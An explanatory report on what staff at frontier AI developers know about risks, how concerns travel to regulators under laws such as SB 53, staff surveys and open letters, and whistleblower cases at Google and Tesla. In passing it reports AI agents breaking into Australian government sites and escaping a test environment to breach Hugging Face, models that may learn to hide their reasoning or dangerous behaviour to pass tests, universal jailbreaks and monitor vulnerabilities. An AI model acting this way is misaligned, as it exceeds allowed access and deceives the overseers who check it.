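# What employees at AI developers know about AI risks, what they have reported, and whether it reaches regulators

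## What can staff at an AI company see that a regulator cannot?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's transparency law, SB 53 (September 2025), defines them as companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and calls them "large" if they take in over $500 million a year.

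People at these companies know different things depending on their jobs. Researchers and engineers train the models. Testers, some of them contractors, check whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a pathogen. Security staff try to stop thieves from copying the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Other teams monitor how customers use the product, and policy staff write the rules and deal with governments. All of them are insiders, and so are people who used to do these jobs.

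Several authorities (public bodies that can act on a report) might want to hear from staff at AI companies. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects safety reports from developers, and the Attorney General can sue. The European AI Office receives reports about general-purpose models sold in the EU. Police have an interest when a user seems about to hurt someone. But AI regulators depend mostly on what developers send them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

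In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the protections work and how large the risks are. The signatories were campaigning for a right to speak, so they had reason to stress this point, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains much the same assessment. According to the report, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and they leave much of this undisclosed.

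### Five kinds of knowledge

Risk-relevant knowledge is what an insider has observed, or can competently judge, about how a company's AI could cause serious harm. Test results are the most straightforward kind. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company held the model back because it fell short on safety. The people who ran the tests knew this before anyone outside the company did. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders would have had to rely on what it chose to disclose in the launch documents.

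Staff can also see models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was officially announced on 7 April. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, so Anthropic later limited it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The gap varies a lot between models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. It had GPT-5 for at least three weeks, which is how long the outside testing group METR had access. Some insiders also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests.

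Security weaknesses are harder to see, even from inside. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites his work in favour of more openness. Rein could find the vulnerabilities as an outsider because he had an insider's access, which a company can grant to anyone it likes.

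Staff can also see the process behind a model, including how long the testers had, how many people worked on safety, and which steps were skipped. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Safety staff read this working for signs of trouble, and a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to make it look better. Anthropic stated that it was uncertain how far the incident involving Mythos Preview had affected the final model's reasoning. If the developer cannot tell, an outsider who has only the finished model has very little chance of noticing the mistake, but an engineer reading the training code might spot it quickly.

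The last kind of information is what users are doing. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) treats a released system's logs, which the company keeps, as the primary source on how people use it and how it behaves in practice. Anthropic has published figures showing that people use Claude heavily for software and technical writing, but only staff could see from the same logs that a customer had asked about poisons every night for a month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) finds that disclosure is worst in this area. In a 2024 index, which predates SB 53, 14 major developers averaged 15% for openness about the downstream impact of their models, compared with 31% for how they reduce risks and 47% for the risks themselves.

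### What reaches a regulator in the ordinary course

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to tell developers what a good report on internal model use would contain, but it is also a fair list of the information outsiders normally lack. They ask for logs of misbehaviour that staff have observed in internal models, including minor cases. They also ask how much model-written code goes into production without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the automated monitors catch. On security, they ask how many employees and contractors can use the helpful-only versions or access the weights, how often staff have broken security rules, and what happened in any breach.

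Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily disclosed some of this information. Anthropic's risk reports include several items on the list by Delaney and colleagues, who drew on those reports. Both companies have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. Charnock and colleagues record that the testers found universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards on almost any request.

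Developers have to tell regulators less than their staff can see. Under SB 53, a large developer must give the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Kwon and Casper point out that officials get the summary without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check it. Officials also cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. In the EU, developers must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, so they may never have to submit one for a model that stays inside the company.

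Companies have reasons to withhold information, and some are good. Competitors would like to know how a rival allocates its computing power. A description of how a company catches disloyal employees could help them avoid detection, which is why Delaney and colleagues would send that part to regulators in a confidential annex. These risks justify keeping the details from the public, but they are a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

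### Observation, judgement and forecast

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose that a developer has promised in its framework to spend ten days testing whether each new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer then brings the launch date forward, and testing stops on day four, with 60 of 150 tasks done and the score below the danger threshold. A tester could describe this hypothetical case in quite different ways.

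An employee who says "We stopped after 60 of the 150 tasks" is reporting an observation. An investigator can check it against the test logs or ask someone else who was there, and it hardly matters whether the witness is a junior contractor or the head of research. The usual problem is that the witness saw only part of the testing, and another team might have run the other 90 tasks elsewhere.

An employee's claim that sixty tasks were too few to rule out the danger is an expert judgement, so logs cannot settle it. The sensible way to check it is to give the same material to other specialists who have no stake in the answer. The employee's competence matters for a claim like this. Someone who has spent weeks with the model may know things about it that a visiting expert would miss, or may be making the claim only out of anger about the deadline.

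"Somebody will use this model in an attack within two years" is a forecast. When it is made, a listener can examine only the reasoning behind it and the forecaster's past record. Waiting to see what happens is not a reliable test, because if people prevent the attack in response to the warning, the warning will look like a false alarm.

People who raise concerns tend to mix facts with forecasts, often in one sentence. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, defined a "risk-related concern" broadly enough to include both present and possible future harm. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, Saunders (2024) said he resigned because he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches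 people at nearly all mental work. This is a forecast about the company's conduct, based on a judgement of the people who run it. A senator might find it persuasive but could not check it as they could check a date.

### From noticing to official action

The first step toward any official action is for someone to notice that the test was shortened. The tester who ran it knows, and perhaps two or three colleagues do too. The contractor who wrote the tasks may never learn how many were run, and whoever drafts the public report may receive the score without that number.

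Next the tester has to judge whether cutting the test short was serious. The missing 90 tasks may have been near-copies of the first 60, or they may have been the long ones, in which the model works with software tools for hours and shows what it can do. Whether the omission matters legally is a separate question. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers actual catastrophic harm, theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An incomplete test is none of these, but a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The promise of ten days therefore matters a great deal, because if the company had written "appropriate testing" instead, there might be no violation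 to report.

The tester then raises the concern internally, with a manager, a hotline or the board. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. Some people never raise their concerns because they are afraid or expect nothing to change. Others get a good answer, for example that an outside laboratory finished the tasks last week, and rightly drop the matter.

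The company can then delay the launch and run the remaining tasks, launch and admit that the test was short, or publish a summary that truthfully says the model scored below the danger line but doesn't mention the short test. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable ones made in good faith. Lawyers could disagree about whether the summary broke this rule or fell under the exception.

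An AI company can know that its systems have harmed a government before that government does, as a 2026 case shows. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government health statistics website (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*). It happened during an internal test (Hall, *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). The agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Australian officials heard about it almost three months after the breach, and OpenAI apologised for not notifying them promptly once it discovered the breaches (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Days later the company disclosed a further breach of an Australian agency (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another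 hack into a government agency in Australia*).

If the company in the invented case does nothing, the tester can tell a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. This is external disclosure, and it makes the tester a whistleblower, whose legal protection depends on the job and on who receives the report. The tester also has to know which office takes the report. California's online portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts reports of critical safety incidents and developers' summaries of internal risk. The shortened test is neither. An employee's report that a developer has broken the law should go to the Attorney General.

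Finally, an official has to understand the report and act on it. A lawyer who reads that 60 of 150 tasks were run needs someone to explain whether that matters, and then needs the logs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* lists seven advantages that AI companies hold over anyone seeking evidence in a dispute: access to the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The tester's report makes up for part of this, mainly because the lawyer can learn from it which document to request. Even if the Attorney General sues and wins, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company starts to count as large, and paying it would not get the other 90 tasks run.

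### What leaves a trace

Researchers and journalists piece together what staff know from several kinds of evidence, each with its own bias. Surveys and interviews can reach staff who never complained, but only if they agree to answer. Open letters show what people are willing to sign, though some sign anonymously. Five of the thirteen signatories of a 2024 letter still worked at an AI company, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. Leaked documents may be genuine, but the leaker chose which ones to release. Court filings can reveal material that a company would never have volunteered, but only on the points in dispute. Testimony comes from a named person who can answer questions.

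These sources all over-represent concerns that ended in conflict. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) assembled cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to learn why people report and how the process runs. Such a collection includes only people who blew the whistle. A tester who complains and sees the remaining tasks run within days has no reason to write an open letter or file a lawsuit. Official records will fill little of this gap. Employees' reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries due from 2027 will be anonymised and cover only concerns that reached the state. Large developers must show their officers and directors, at least once a quarter, what comes in through the anonymous internal route, but SB 53 does not require them to publish even the number of reports.

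## What do surveys, interviews and joint letters show about what staff believe?

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of staff at the frontier developers. The nearest substitutes are interviews that a small consultancy did for the US State Department, two open letters with about a thousand or more signatures each, small polls Anthropic ran of its own employees, and large surveys of AI researchers in general. These show fairly well what worries some staff, but are much less informative about how many of their colleagues agree.

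### The Gladstone interviews, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a report on AI risks from Gladstone AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone was a four-person firm founded the year before to write such reports and brief officials. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people. These included American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the AI companies.

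The summary of the report gives no figure for how many of the two hundred worked at an AI company, so the number could be ten or a hundred. VentureBeat mentions both researchers and executives, and *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as employers of some of them.

One employee worried that their company had, in the report's words, a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another thought their company could not contain the artificial general intelligence it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer can do this by training a model on the test questions in advance, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour this way is easier than removing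 the behaviour.

The complaint about security had wider support. Harris and colleagues wrote that many technical staff privately thought their companies could not stop a skilled attacker from stealing their models. They added that such thefts would probably succeed unless the government helped the companies prevent them, and might already have happened. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that some staff were extremely worried about how management's incentives shaped key decisions. Many of them had thought about going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did.

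This testimony is hard to evaluate because Gladstone withheld the names of the speakers and their companies, which protected the speakers but left outsiders unable to check their accounts. Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers were on course to avoid a catastrophe. Researchers who thought things were going fine had much less reason to seek out Gladstone. Harris told GZERO Media that talking to friends at the AI companies had partly shaped the founders' views, so some of the contacts predate the project.

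OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Perrigo asked for comment. The State Department's name gave the report some weight, but the report's first page has a disclaimer that its views are not the government's. Harris and colleagues conceded that some of their recommendations, which included a new agency to license advanced AI, might be flawed, and that too much regulation could harm innovation. These caveats are reasons to be careful with the policy proposals, but they don't show whether the staff were right about security.

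The firm met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere again that spring, and The Washington Times (2024) reported the same complaint about weak security. This is only slight confirmation, because the same people asked the questions. The interviews also date from when the authors used GPT-4 as their reference point for an advanced model, so they are poor evidence of how companies protect their models now.

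### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of staff signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Their only request was for the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

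A joint letter from AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 names on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It had more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down later, and were not asking any company to do so that summer. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and one that agrees to slow down with others needs a way to check that they are complying. Experts who spoke to Nolan had in mind rules that would bind every company at once, with a neutral party to verify compliance, and some compared this to nuclear arms control. Someone could sign in good conscience whether they wanted a slowdown immediately or thought one would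 probably never be necessary.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but the signatories' own comments suggest this isn't equally true of all of them. By the time 1,171 people had signed, 76 had added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience of testing what AI can do, was still shocked by the recent pace. The commenters wrote in a personal capacity. Since they felt strongly enough to comment, their views shouldn't be treated as typical of the other thousand or so signatories.

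Most of this is forecast and judgement, and the statement contains no test results or accounts of incidents. The statement came out soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan thought the breach had helped to cause the alarm, but David Krueger, an AI researcher outside the companies, guessed that many signatories felt "just a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, came closer to reporting an observation by citing two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software.

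Senior managers also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

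This makes the signatures quite different from the thirteen on the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, where most of the current employees stayed anonymous. An Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. In one way that makes the list a better guide to opinion, since fewer people will have kept quiet out of fear. But some may have signed because their manager had, and a signature that carries no risk is weak evidence of how strongly someone feels.

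The 1,324 signatories were a minority of the combined workforce at their companies. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put Anthropic's staff at 3,000 in late 2025. The signatories would have made up 44% of that number even if they had all worked there, and they were spread over at least four large companies and several small ones. Calculating the exact share would require the number of signatories at each company and the headcounts for July 2026. If the four large companies had 12,000 relevant staff between them, a round number used for illustration, the share would be about 11%.

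Many people didn't sign, and it's hard to know why. Some presumably disagreed. Others may have missed the statement in its first week, disliked the idea of involving the US government, or thought the request too weak to be worth signing.

### The letter on military use

Five months earlier, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. The signatories urged their employers to refuse it too. They believed officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy they wrote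 "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

Adding these names to the July total would not show that two thousand insiders think AI is dangerous. Some people may be counted twice, and this dispute was about which uses a company should permit, so a person could sign while believing that the models work perfectly. The main question, whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens, is a matter of policy and ethics that someone who has never seen an unreleased model can judge as well as an engineer at Google. The signatories' jobs gave them influence over their employers but little special knowledge of that question. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because staff may know how often a model makes mistakes that would matter in combat.

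### Surveys of AI researchers in general

Joint letters attract people who agree with them, a problem surveys can avoid by choosing whom to ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two rounds of a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2022, the group surveyed researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part (17% of those contacted). In October 2023, it extended the survey to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses (15%).

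The surveys asked participants to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023, the median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

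Three further questions, each put to a random part of the sample, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked how likely AI advances were to cause this, and the median answer was 5%. The second asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second median should have been no higher than the first, because the second question covers only some of the same cases. The third question added a time limit of a hundred years, and its median was also 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that wording affects the answers to many of their questions. It seems safe to conclude that a typical respondent did not regard the risk as negligible, but unwise to put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

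They also asked about the idea behind the 2026 statement, specifically whether technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median answer was about an even chance. When participants chose the rate of progress that would make them most optimistic, 35% wanted it slower, 27% wanted no change and 39% wanted it faster. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

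Worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about AI, which would skew the results. AI Impacts writes in its *FAQ* that it tried to limit this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and offering payment, and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The best check, in effect, comes from respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and so had little reason to take part as campaigners. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

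The survey probably represents the people it sampled fairly well, but those people are not the staff of frontier developers. Grace and colleagues selected participants by their publications, which includes academics around the world but excludes engineers who don't publish and most of the security staff, policy staff and contractors at AI companies. AI Impacts looked at people in industry separately, and their median was also at least 5%. But "industry" includes any company whose employees write papers, and a researcher at a small robotics firm has no more access to OpenAI's unreleased models than a professor does.

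The questions are also about the long-run future of humanity, so the answers can't show whether a respondent's employer recently cut a safety test short. The answers date from 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By July 2026, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment on the statement, was listing "frontier math breakthroughs" among AI's achievements. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

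### What Anthropic asks its own staff

Developers can survey their own staff whenever they like. Anthropic does so for the narrow purpose of helping to judge how close a model is to doing its researchers' work. It publishes some of the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes an internal survey on model use, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes another.

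For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skills, the company included the survey among its tests of how well the model works on its own. A reader's post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes the results. Of the 18 participants, one thought Mythos Preview could already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of getting there with three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its tasks. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall after clarification.

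One in eighteen is about 6%, but even if Anthropic had picked the eighteen at random from its research staff, the 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 27%. Anthropic may well be right that some respondents misunderstood the question. But following up only with people who gave the alarming answer can only lower the count, so it would be better to question the other seventeen in the same way.

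These answers are still useful because the respondents had used the model and were answering a fairly concrete question. But they are evidence about capability, and only indirectly about danger. A researcher might think Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague and welcome that. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. That is the company's overall assessment, and individual employees may disagree with it.

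In August 2025, Anthropic ran a bigger survey, asking 132 of its engineers and researchers, around 4% of its 3,000 staff, how they used Claude at work. It recruited them through internal channels and direct outreach. It also held 53 detailed interviews. According to Entrepreneur, employees reported that AI made them more productive, and some worried about losing their skills, working less with other people, or losing their jobs.

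Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was not about catastrophic risk, and its method would not have suited the subject, because the first item on the questionnaire is the respondent's name. People may be happy to tell their employer by name that they use Claude for half of their coding, but they would probably be more guarded about whether they trust the leadership to delay a launch.

### An outside survey of staff

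The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It was open in June 2026 to anyone working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI wanted to know whether staff were aware of concerns that someone could raise, what stopped people from speaking up, how companies evaluated the concerns they received, and which channels staff used. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

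AIWI has to protect its survey respondents while verifying that they work at AI companies. It doesn't require people to name their employer. To keep out impostors, it relies on its recruitment methods, trivia that only insiders would know, and checks for contradictory answers. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. These statements may be compatible if, for example, AIWI tracks how people move through the form but not who they are. Even so, a nervous employee could reasonably close the page after reading both.

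Even a large response would not show what proportion of staff have concerns, because people choose whether to take part, and those with something to report have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a whistleblowing group's survey. The report may be more informative about the people who do have concerns, for instance whether they told a manager and what happened next. Neither *Pacing the Frontier* nor the AI Impacts surveys included such questions.

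## What happened when staff at Google, Tesla and Microsoft raised concerns?

Individual cases can show what happens to staff who complain, which surveys have not yet done. Between 2018 and 2024, four people at Google, Tesla and Microsoft raised concerns about their employers' technology, and enough is public to follow each case from first complaint to outcome. AIWI has published summaries of all four cases and credits each with some effect on the company. It did not contact the companies, and several of its claims seem overstated when compared with other records.

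### Jack Poulson and Google's search engine for China

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google, worked on making search more accurate across languages. He did not work on the censored search engine, code-named Dragonfly, that Google was developing for China, and he learned of it when the news site The Intercept exposed it on 1 August 2018. Until then, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. The Intercept (2018) pointed out that Google could have built Poulson's work into Dragonfly without telling him.

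Poulson complained to his managers in early August and decided in the middle of the month to resign. He posted his resignation letter on an internal network on 20 August and left on 31 August. Some colleagues urged him to wait, since Google might still drop the plan, but he thought he was more likely to influence the decision if he left before Google made it. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for an ombudsman to assess the project. Poulson believed only about five people, including him, had resigned over it.

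Google cut off employees' access to documents about Dragonfly. After leaks from a company-wide meeting, it also stopped remote staff from watching these meetings on their own computers. In AIWI's *Jack Poulson*, Poulson recalls being told at his exit interview that Google could forgive his politics unless he did something "unforgivable, like speaking to the press". Google declined to comment on an individual employee and described its work on Dragonfly as exploratory.

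Poulson did speak to the press, and on 24 September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright. The committee printed his letter in the hearing record, *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025). Poulson said he could directly verify that a prototype let a Chinese partner company look up a user's searches by phone number. He also described a blacklist that included "human rights" and the Mandarin for "student protest", and code to ensure that searches returned only government-approved air quality data. An investigator with access to the prototype could have checked these claims in an afternoon.

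His fourth point, based on one reviewer's account, was a "catastrophic failure" of Google's internal privacy review. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) reported that reviewers had approved parts of the code after hearing that it involved no user data. They looked again once the project became public and concluded that their colleagues had deliberately misled them. In a footnote, Poulson reminded the senators that Google had promised to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years in a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. If engineers had misled the reviewers, the FTC might have had grounds to ask whether that programme worked.

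At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz cited press reports and asked Enright whether Dragonfly existed. Enright confirmed that it did, but said that he was "not clear on the contours" of the project and that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. Cruz then asked whether it worried Enright that more than twice as many employees had protested against a Pentagon project. AIWI records no government action against Google after the hearing.

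Dragonfly nevertheless stalled within three months. Its engineers had been studying searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a web directory owned by Google. The privacy team, which nobody had told, learned about this from the press and confronted the executives in charge. Google then barred the engineers from using the data, which "effectively" ended the work, according to two sources (The Intercept, *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, 2018). In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project (transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, Senator Hawley's office, 2019).

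AIWI says that Poulson's advocacy contributed to the project's termination. That may be true, but the original leak came before he knew about the project, and the privacy team, unlike him, could cut off data that the project needed. His clearest contribution was to put specific details on the public record under his own name. Google's director of security and privacy disputed reports that the company had sidelined her staff.

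Poulson had also argued that Dragonfly broke Google's AI Principles, which ruled out technology whose purpose violated human rights. In February 2025, three senators told Google in a letter that it had recently reversed promises made in those principles, according to *Senators Markey, Merkley, Welch Press Google on Changes to AI Commitments* (Office of Senator Merkley, 2025).

### Timnit Gebru and the paper on language models

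Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. Very little in it was secret, because it surveyed published research and had 128 references.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four concerns in a draft. Training large models uses a lot of energy. The datasets are too big to check properly for racist or otherwise abusive text. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might actually understand language. Because the models write so convincingly, people can use them to mislead others. The draft cited an estimate that one elaborate training method would emit 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The same source estimated about two-thirds of a ton for training BERT, a model Google used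 in its search engine, so emissions depended heavily on the method.

Gebru's inside knowledge concerned how Google handled the paper. By her account, she told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing, and sent a draft to more than thirty researchers. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged her to think about the technology's downsides. The paper passed internal review and was submitted to a conference. In late November a vice president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to withdraw it or remove the Google staff's names within about a week.

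Gebru's manager then read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws, because Kacholia had told him not to send it to her. Gebru replied with six pages of comments. On 1 December she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. If Google refused, she said, she would leave after taking time to settle her team. The same day she wrote to a mailing list for women in Google's AI research group, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference, and to consider pressure from outside the company.

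Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer published alongside Gebru's own email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also thought the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had set conditions for staying, and Google declined them and accepted her decision to resign.

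Some of Dean's criticisms are open to doubt. The draft that MIT Technology Review read did mention research on efficiency and bias, though it argued that this research fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. The dispute over notice is harder to settle, because telling the policy team about a planned paper is different from submitting the finished text for approval.

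Gebru and Google agree on most of the facts of her departure. She offered to leave, but at a later date and only if Google refused her conditions. Google ended her employment immediately and cited an email she had sent to colleagues as a reason. "Fired" describes this better than "resigned", although she was the first to raise the possibility of leaving.

Gebru's complaints stayed inside Google until the dispute became public, and she did not take them to a regulator. Nine members of Congress wrote to Google that December, asking it to explain her departure. They raised bias in language models, corporate influence over AI research and the company's lack of diversity, according to *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* in the newsletter alphabetworkers. AIWI calls the letter "a formal inquiry from US Congress", but the nine members had no power to make Google answer.

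In February 2021, Google finished an internal investigation and declined to publish the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that, following the investigation, Google would tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline its process for publishing research, hire more staff to work on employee retention, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity. None of these measures changed how the company tested or released language models.

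Google also brought its responsible AI teams together under one executive, Marian Croak. AIWI says Gebru's case contributed to the "establishment" of Google's responsible AI unit, but Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, describe a reorganisation of existing teams. On 19 February, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the Ethical AI team's other leader. She had used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and Google accused her of taking confidential documents.

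### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla's driver assistance

Lukasz Krupski was a service technician for Tesla in Norway. AIWI writes that he reported safety concerns after an incident he had helped to prevent, and that Tesla then subjected him to surveillance and sanctions. He also found that he could search confidential company files he had no need to see, including personal data about employees and thousands of customer complaints about cars accelerating or braking unexpectedly.

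Krupski said that Tesla ignored his attempts to raise these concerns internally. He gave the files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published its first stories about them in May 2023. Tesla said former employees had stolen the data. That August, it notified the attorney general of Maine that two former employees had broken its security policies, in a breach affecting more than 75,000 people. This is a serious charge against whoever took the files, but it also makes Krupski's complaint that Tesla had protected them badly more believable.

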